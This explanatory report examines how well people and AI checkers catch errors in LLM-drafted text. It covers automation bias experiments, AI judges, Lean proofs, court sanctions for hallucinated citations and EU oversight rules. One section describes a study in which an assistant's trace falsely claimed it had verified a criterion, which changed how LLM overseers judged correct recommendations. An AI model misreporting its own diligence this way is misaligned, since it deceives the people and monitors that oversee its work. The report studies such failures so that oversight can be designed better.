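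Offering raters alternative answers didn't make them notice the alternatives. When the answer Sonnet favoured was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% when judging which of two replies a user would prefer. They did worse than if they had picked at random, even though they couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured. Sonnet's reasons may have persuaded them, or the items may have misled both people and models. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on the cultural questions it filled in 96% of the parts, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers.

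Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show cause and effect. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no records showing that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. Each kind of help also came from only one model, and the effects varied greatly between datasets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but the candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on factual questions, for which the assistant couldn't search the web. The drop in accuracy on items the model got wrong is probably not just a difference between raters, because it was similar with both methods and randomised experiments have also found that wrong advice misleads people.

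*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment in which an AI caught most false headlines but did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. ChatGPT's checks did not improve it (−4.5 points, 95% confidence interval −10.0 to 0.9), while fact-checks written by people raised it by 18 points.

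ChatGPT caught 90% of the false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and was unsure about 13. Its checks lowered belief by 12.8 points in the true headlines it called false, and raised belief by 9.1 points in the false headlines it was unsure about. The human fact-checks helped mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed. A current model with web search would presumably confirm many more, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well today's systems would do. It does show why tests of an AI checker should measure how often it rejects true claims and how often it is unsure, as well as how many false claims it catches.

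Advice that helps people at the time may also fail to improve their judgment without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items without it. Discussing items with the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 points on average. On the new items, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because people missed more fakes.

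MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline "compared to before the study started", but the paper compares the tests that followed the chatbot conversations in weeks 0 and 4. On the items people judged at the start of each session, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. The researchers think short-term dependence or tiredness may explain part of the steeper drop. Everyone used the chatbot, so there was no control group. The study is fairly good evidence that people didn't learn to spot fakes from these conversations, but much weaker evidence that they lost a skill they already had. It also can't show how people respond to bad advice, because the researchers removed the six items the chatbot got wrong.

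Danry told MIT News that people learn better from chatbots that ask questions than from ones that give answers. The evidence for this is correlational, so the design is reasonable to test but not yet an established remedy.

### An AI that selects what the reader sees

If advice makes people repeat a model's errors, one alternative is for people and the model to answer separately, and then to choose between their answers. Shi and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy this could achieve. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, and raters without help were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong. A selector that always chose the right answer when either had it would therefore score 78.0%.

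That figure is less promising than it looks, because an ideal selector must already know the right answers. If every question had been yes-or-no, random guesses would have been right on half the questions Sonnet got wrong, and an ideal selector choosing between Sonnet's answers and the guesses would have scored about 83%. The researchers also chose tasks that were hard for models and excluded some on which a model scored over 95%, so people would have far fewer errors to correct in ordinary drafts.

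A real selector has to choose between the person and the AI without having the correct answer, usually based on how confident each is. Shi and colleagues tested this kind of routing in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, model and type of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. One rule chose the person's answer on 83 more items than a simpler rule did, which corrected 17 of Sonnet's errors but introduced 16 new ones.

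The main problem was that confidence is a weak guide to who is right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the human raters, the right answer had the higher agreement 64% of the time. Confidence is least useful when the model is sure of a wrong answer. On 39 items about dangerous instructions to a household robot, people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time, so a rule that compared confidence never used the people's answers.

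Routing helped a little in some cases. Across all test items, using the answer from whichever was more confident, the model or the unaided raters, scored about 0.9 points higher than using the model alone, with either Sonnet or Gemini. But a small average gain would not reassure an officer who never sees the claim about the embankment because the AI is sure of it. Claims where a mistake would do serious harm should still go to her, however confident the AI is.

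An AI can also select evidence for the reader without giving a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. This is consistent with the CSIRO experiment, where readers caught far more errors with retrieved passages than with LLM explanations beside the answers. The officer could ask an LLM to list every warning in the engineers' report with its page number, then compare the list with the briefing. The LLM might leave a warning out, and these studies did not test such a request. But because the list would be drawn from the report itself, it could lead her to page 61.

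### An AI that replaces the reader

Organisations with more drafts than reviewers may let one LLM approve another's work. The overseer may then accept whatever the other model writes about how carefully it worked. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five LLM overseers and 19 tasks. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria, such as good food and a low price. The recommendation either met them all or failed one. The overseers also saw customer reviews, and whenever the recommendation failed a criterion, one of the reviews revealed it.

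The researchers varied the procedural trace, an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken. Some recommendations had no trace, while others had a short summary or a detailed walk through each criterion. The most elaborate traces included a false claim that the assistant had verified the criterion the recommendation broke. In 4,551 judgements, the overseers caught 99% to 100% of the errors whatever the trace. But when the reviews didn't name the restaurants they described, the share of correct recommendations that the overseers rejected rose from 39% without a trace to 60% with the most elaborate one. For the worst model, Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose from 58% to 96%. For two Claude Opus models, it rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, increases that could be due to chance.

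About 60% of the overseers' stated reasons for these false rejections were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. With the most elaborate trace, labelling each review with its restaurant reduced Qwen's false rejection rate from 96% to 65%. An organisation that uses an AI overseer should therefore label the evidence clearly and consider leaving out the drafting model's account of its own diligence.

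Chen and colleagues also calculate that if half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a detailed trace prevents seven missed errors but adds 105 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false rejection. In an office where 5% of drafts are wrong, the same rates would prevent fewer than one missed error per 1,000 drafts and add about 200 false rejections, so a missed error would have to be about 285 times as harmful. The near-perfect catch rate in this experiment probably wouldn't carry over to long documents, because the evidence was always in view and each error broke just one criterion.

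A Mayo Clinic study makes a better case for replacement. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, compared an LLM with physicians in judging 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant. Two physicians judged each exchange separately and then settled their disagreements, with help from a third if necessary. The LLM flagged 322 of the 357 answers the physicians considered wrong or inadequate (90%) and wrongly flagged 50 of the 928 they considered right (5%). If the clinic had used only the answers the LLM passed, the share with a problem would have fallen from 28% to 4%.

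The judge and the assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they might easily have shared blind spots. The judge probably did well because it could compare the answers with approved clinical guidance and used detailed rules that physicians had helped refine on 132 simulated questions. The figures don't include errors that both the physicians and the judge missed, and an average is little guide to the danger posed by the 35 bad answers that the judge passed. Collaco and colleagues recommend using the judge for monitoring, with physicians still reviewing uncertain or safety-sensitive exchanges.

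### Keeping a measured human part

An organisation can let an AI check most of its text and still find out how well the check works if people verify some of the text themselves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong and an AI checker has the same error rates as the Mayo judge. It would flag about 96 claims, 45 of them wrong, and pass about 904, 5 of them wrong. Reviewers would then look up only about a tenth of the claims. Nearly half of those claims would be wrong, which might also help the reviewers stay alert.

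The 904 claims that the AI passed still need an audit, ideally by someone who can't see the AI's verdict. Only about one in 180 of them is wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain no errors 58% of the time. By the 3/n rule, an error-free sample would show only that fewer than about 3% are wrong. Planting errors among the 1,000 would show much sooner whether the AI catches nearer 90% or 50% of errors. The organisation needs both the audit and the planted errors, because planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

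Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, work out how to divide such checking between AI and people at the lowest cost. Their method, SCALE, tests whether the share of faulty items in a large collection is at an acceptable level or a specified higher one:

1. People and the AI both judge a pilot sample, which shows how often and in what way the AI is wrong.
2. For each further item, the method chooses an AI score, a human verdict, or an AI score followed by a human verdict if the score leaves enough doubt.
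3. The method updates the evidence after each result and stops once it clearly favours one of the two levels.

In the researchers' numerical example, SCALE cost up to 39% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. It saved most when human review was neither very cheap nor very expensive. However, the method treats the human verdict as correct, which is optimistic given how often reviewers miss errors. It also judges a collection as a whole, so the council could use it to check whether its briefings are accurate enough in general, but not whether this week's briefing is safe to send.

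According to a theoretical result Kohli describes, an AI judge that is no more capable than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of human-verified items such an audit needs by more than half, even with the best statistical correction.

### Machine-checked proofs

Formal mathematics is the strongest case for letting a machine replace the reader. Mathematicians or AI systems write a statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before. The kernel applies fixed rules instead of predicting text, so it doesn't miss the errors an LLM tends to miss, and it rejects an invalid argument however elegant it is. Kernel bugs are possible but extremely rare. *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug* describes one that was exposed by a failed attempt to disprove the Collatz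 conjecture. Lean's developers quickly fixed it.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement says what people meant. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk" and make it the human's responsibility. A lecture in a mini-course at VIASM in Hanoi (2026) likewise tells students that the human's job "moves upstream", to asking whether these are the right statements.

A Lean-checked proof from 2026 shows why the statement needs careful reading. OpenAI published the proof, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published result was narrower than the announcement had suggested. The official prize problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them resolves it. OpenAI proved statements C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The proof is correct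 and answers the prize question as written. But it doesn't show that a fluid can develop infinite speeds without an outside force, and anyone who took the news to mean that could discover the mistake only by reading the statement.

A subtler case arose in May 2026, after an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) announced that the company's AI had formally verified the result in Lean. Mathematicians who read the formal version found that it assumed a deep theorem of number theory and proved the counterexample from it. Mathematicians already accept that theorem, so the counterexample stands, but Lean had checked only the step from the theorem to the counterexample.

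AI systems now often write the formal statement as well as the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then proves it, while a separate checker verifies every step. If the translation is wrong, the checker will approve a valid proof of something else. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues study this problem by requiring two LLM judges from different developers to agree that a translation is faithful. This is stricter than accepting any statement Lean can read, but it again relies on LLM judges with overlapping errors, for the one step Lean can't check.

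A correct proof may also be of little use. A commenter in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) discussed a set of AI solutions to Erdős problems, 137 of them fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. The commenter wrote that formal checking could help separate the two groups but could do much less to help people judge whether the results were interesting.

The officer could similarly use a short piece of ordinary software to confirm that every cost in her briefing matches a table in the engineers' report. She would still have to check that the table is the right one, and not one for a cheaper scheme the engineers rejected.

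### Whether anyone can delegate interpretation

Lawyers are debating whether an AI can take over the interpretive step. Some scholars and judges have asked LLMs what words in contracts and statutes mean. Kevin Newsom, a US federal judge, asked them about "landscaping" and "physically restrained" in two of his cases. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein raise two objections. First, small changes to the model, its settings or the question can change the answer enough to alter the outcome of a case. Second, even a stable answer might measure the wrong thing. They compare this to surveying breakfast-cereal consumers about the surface temperature of the sun, which would measure only what those people believe, however large and well run the survey was.

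They take no position on whether interpretation is intrinsically human, as some scholars argue it is, and discuss what supporters would have to show before courts could rely on the method. Better evidence could therefore answer their objections, but not the argument that LLM text is not testimony, because that argument concerns who vouches for the words.

People can arguably delegate a question once they have settled what it means, and the Mayo judge supports this. Its instructions defined which questions the assistant should answer, what made an answer adequate, and how to handle borderline cases. Given those rules, an LLM's classification matched the physicians' final one in 93.1% of exchanges. People still did the interpreting, but they did it in advance, and the same rules were then used for 1,285 exchanges.

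Written criteria rarely capture everything that people mean, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how LLMs and another kind of AI judge score work against written criteria. The two kinds tended to make the same errors. Both may have read the criteria too literally or missed unwritten conventions that human raters follow, but the data aren't enough to tell these explanations from others, such as disagreement among the raters.

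The reply seems right for narrow questions whose answers a person can audit, such as whether every figure in the briefing matches the engineers' report. It is harder to delegate the question of whether the briefing gives a fair picture of the remaining risk, because what counts as fair depends on what the councillors have to decide. The officer could turn part of that question into a criterion by requiring the briefing to mention any structure that the engineers think may fail within a year. An LLM with the full report could probably apply that criterion and find the embankment. But if the engineers also warned that the repairs would close the station road for a month, the briefing could leave out the closure and still pass unless she had also set a criterion about disruption.

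## Second reviewers, signatures and legal duties

The officer could ask a colleague to read her briefing instead of a second LLM. Many organisations require a second reader and a signature for important documents. In April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion containing AI errors despite having both safeguards, as well as a written AI policy and compulsory training.

### The Sullivan & Cromwell filing

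Sullivan & Cromwell represented liquidators in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings, a Cambodian conglomerate. On 9 April, the firm filed an emergency motion with a Manhattan bankruptcy court, asking for some of the relief without notice to the other side. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, another firm in the case, caught errors in the motion. In a letter to the judge dated Saturday 18 April, the Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich wrote that he had learned of the errors on Thursday evening (*In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al*, 2026). He apologised to the court and said he had phoned Boies Schiller to thank them and apologise. Sullivan & Cromwell also filed a corrected motion.

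Dietderich described the rules that should have prevented this. Lawyers at the firm can use generative AI only after completing two training modules, which tell them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual requires them to check every answer and citation independently. Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the policy. The firm also has a general procedure for reviewing citations, but the reviewers missed the AI's inaccurate citations and other errors that seemed to be at least partly human.

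He did not say who reviewed the citations, how long they had or whether they opened the cases, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers skipped the check or looked at the evidence without taking it in. He also did not name the AI program, according to Insurance Journal.

Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* reported "roughly 40 corrections" in the list attached to the letter. The list's 42 entries cover six documents, but the firm found AI errors in only one of those documents.

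| Document | Entries in the list | Errors the firm attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency motion | 21 | Some, but the firm did not say which |
| Two declarations | 17 | None |
| Petition and two procedural motions | 4 | None |
| Total | 42 | In 21 entries at most |

The entries also vary in seriousness. One corrects the volume, page and year of a cited case, while another changes only the paragraph numbers in a reference to a declaration. According to Above the Law, the motion also contained quotations that do not appear in the cases it cited.

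AI errors are hard to tell from manual ones just by looking at them. One of the declarations cited United Nations and Amnesty International reports under the wrong subtitles. These errors look just like an LLM's inventions, but the firm did not believe that AI had caused them. The citation review should have caught both kinds of error, so its failure wasn't only a failure to deal with AI.

### Why a second reader may add little

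Boies Schiller's lawyers were also second readers, but they had good reason to look up the citations because their clients had objected in the case and would benefit if a cited decision didn't support the motion. By contrast, a colleague usually receives a polished draft that someone has presumably checked already, and has other work to finish.

People often make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In Skitka's flight simulator, adding a second person did not measurably reduce errors, though the co-pilots had other work too. In the experiment reported in Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated process either alone or with a partner who had the same job. Those with a partner checked the automation less, and the pairs were no better at finding its failures than people working alone.

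A later experiment suggests that people can make less effort without noticing. For *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half were told that a robot had inspected the boards first, and they could see which defects it had marked. The robot missed five defects towards the end. People working with it found an average of 3.3 of these, while people working alone found 4.2, although both groups searched nearly all of each board and felt they had tried hard. The first inspector was a machine, so the result may not apply fully to two colleagues, but it suggests that a second reader can go over every line of a draft and still pay less attention than a sole reader would.

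Two readers may also miss the same errors, because they see the same fluent text with the same omissions. The previous section's formula for two AI checkers also applies to two human readers. The catch rates and the correlation of 0.3 in this example are invented.

| Arrangement | Errors that escape |
|---|---|
| One reader who catches 60% | 40% |
| Two readers who each catch 60%, with independent misses | 16% |
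| Two readers who each catch 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 | 23% |
| Two readers who each relax and catch 40%, with independent misses | 36% |
| Two readers who each relax and catch 40%, with a correlation of 0.3 | 43% |

In the last row, two readers let through more errors than one reader who feels solely responsible. Even when neither relaxes, the second check may save little or no more time than it takes. In the original example, where the expected loss from an unchecked draft is 60 minutes, a second 10-minute check reduces the expected loss by about 14 minutes if the misses are independent and about 10 if their correlation is 0.3.

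A second reader will probably add more if she works differently from the first. The officer's colleague could list the main warnings in the engineers' report before opening the briefing. The physicians who judged the Mayo Clinic's AI answers took a similar precaution by judging them separately before settling their disagreements. An office could likewise have each reader record objections before seeing the other's.

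### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,334 cases

The best-known early US case of this kind is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. One lawyer did the research, and another signed the brief without reading the cases. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

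Castel attached one of the fake decisions to his ruling as an example, watermarked with an instruction not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, loaded the fake decision's full text anyway, with links to other fake cases. Both removed the text within a few days.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a legal data company, reports that it listed 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. Of the US cases, 885 involved people who represented themselves and 587 involved lawyers. By 23 November the total had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

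Robert also reports that the quarterly number has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem. He may be right, but the recent figures are probably incomplete. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. Errors may also have become harder to spot. A court is more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist than a real one cited for a point it doesn't support.

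The database can't show how often lawyers file unchecked AI text. It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. If judges and opposing lawyers in some court never looked up citations, the database would have no cases from that court.

The total number of AI-assisted filings is also unknown. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a page by a legal software company, divides an earlier US count by roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. But the 40 million include cases that involved no AI-drafted text. The database gives neither the error rate nor the catch rate in the cost model.

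The same problem affects comparisons between firms. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Large firms might appear less often because second reviewers catch most of their errors, but Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the profession, and they may use AI differently.

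### Who answers for an unchecked filing

In US federal courts, the person who signs a filing is responsible for it. Under Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer's signature certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Judge Choe-Groves restated this duty in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* in 2026, after a lawyer disclosed AI errors in a joint brief.

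The duty applies to everyone who signs, not only to the person who used the AI. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities had broken Rule 11(b). Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) reports that the judge fined the lawyer who took responsibility for the errors $5,000 and two others $3,000 each. She released another of the five from further sanctions.

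Requiring a local lawyer to file a brief does not guarantee that a second person checks it. A lawyer from another state usually has to work with a local one, and the federal court in Delaware requires the local lawyer to file all the papers, according to IPDE, a blog on Delaware practice. In *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras*, a 2025 case in Florida, the local lawyer admitted that he had signed and filed a colleague's brief without checking its one hallucinated citation.

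Courts have disagreed about how to treat local lawyers who sign filings that other lawyers drafted. In November 2026, a Delaware federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that she imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but not on the local lawyer, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) had similarly fined the lawyer who drafted a filing but not the local lawyer who also signed it. A Mississippi judge was much stricter. Legal Tech Monitor's *A Pox on Everyone's House* (2026) reports that she sanctioned and disqualified every lawyer on both sides of a case, including local counsel, because they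 had filed hallucinated citations without verifying them.

The Delaware outcome seems fair to the local lawyer, who had almost no time and made no excuses. But leniency towards reviewers who receive documents late could make it easier for firms to keep sending them late, when a second reading is least likely to help. However, the judge still found that the lawyer had breached his duty to check, even though he was not fined.

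A signer can ask someone else to do the checking but still has to answer for the result. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (July 2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty of inquiry to a paralegal or an AI program. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the lawyer blamed a paralegal's review, then filed a corrected brief that still contained false statements of law. Vaquill describes a similar Oregon case in which lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up. Removing a bad citation is not enough, because the claim it supported is left without evidence.

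Courts have begun to expect opposing lawyers to check as well. The ABA Journal describes a California appeal in which the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because its lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications. Courts have since more strongly criticised lawyers who fail to do so. Expecting opponents to check makes some sense, since they have the motive and expertise to find errors, but it makes their clients pay for checking the other side's work.

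In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court made the signer's duty more explicit by amending the state's court rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered an AI certification rule but declined to adopt it, according to Vaquill. A certificate may remind some lawyers to open the cases, and it removes the excuse that they didn't know they had to. But signing it takes a second, like clicking "approve" at a checkpoint. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers would certify that they understand AI is unreliable and still file a faulty AI-drafted brief.

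### What Article 14 requires

The court rules make someone responsible for a text but do not make the errors easier to find. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act tries to address this by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article explicitly mentions automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

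Most office drafting falls outside Article 14, which covers high-risk systems. These include systems for certain uses in areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, as well as safety components of regulated products. An AI system that helps a judge research and interpret the law can qualify, but a law firm's drafting tool generally would not, and neither would the LLM that wrote the officer's briefing. The duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Under amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, they would apply by 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and by 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

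The article requires two human checkers for one use, which is identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, though there are exceptions for some police and border work. Separate checks should make the second person less likely to defer to the first.

The experiments with pilots and AI-trained physicians suggest that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act puts too much of the duty on providers, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for complying with the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and the organisations using the systems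 should be accountable.

### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can be worse than useless. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while research suggests that people can't do what the policies ask. The policies then let a government adopt a flawed or controversial system while reassuring the public that a human makes the final decision. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person overseeing it.

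The signers in the court cases did have the power to check, so they are not perfect examples of this. But a reviewer with hundreds of drafts a day might be. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system without having real control over it. Naito also explains how a reviewer can end up in that position even if the AI gets no worse. Let V be the number of texts to review in a period, L the time each one needs, and C the reviewers' available time. Proper review is possible only if:

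V × L ≤ C

If the workload V × L grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity C grows by a constant amount, the workload will eventually exceed capacity. Hiring only delays this. If the workload grows 30% a year and capacity doesn't otherwise change, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years.

Naito therefore proposes limiting the volume that enters review. Naito is writing about courts, patent offices and journals, which have to deal with whatever outsiders submit, and assumes that the volume will keep growing. A council has more control because it can ask for fewer AI-drafted briefings.

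Green proposes shifting the main burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Green's premise may be too strong for checking text. Readers in the CSIRO experiment caught far more wrong answers with passages from the source than with an LLM's explanations, so people's ability to oversee a system depends heavily on what they have to work with. Green's argument still holds, and the demand for evidence is more reasonable as a result, because an agency can't assume that its own arrangement works well.

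Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable but would keep them and design institutions around their failings. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares the problem to democratic government, which uses elections, courts and divided powers because it does not assume that officials are competent or honest. Laux derives six principles from this comparison:

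- Overseers should justify their decisions.
- They should hold their role for a limited period.
- More than one person should take part in decisions.
- Each overseeing institution should have limited powers.
- People should be able to challenge decisions and hold overseers accountable.
- The process should be transparent.

Laux also distinguishes oversight that forms part of a decision from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards. The officer's approval is the first kind, because the briefing can't go to the council without it. If another officer later audited a sample of approved briefings, that would be the second.

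These are principles for designing institutions, without measured catch rates. The one about collective decisions needs particular care, because adding a colleague may achieve little if both people relax or miss the same errors. To meet Green's demand for evidence, the council could plant errors in some briefings before relying on two signatures, and compare what two officers catch with what one catches alone.
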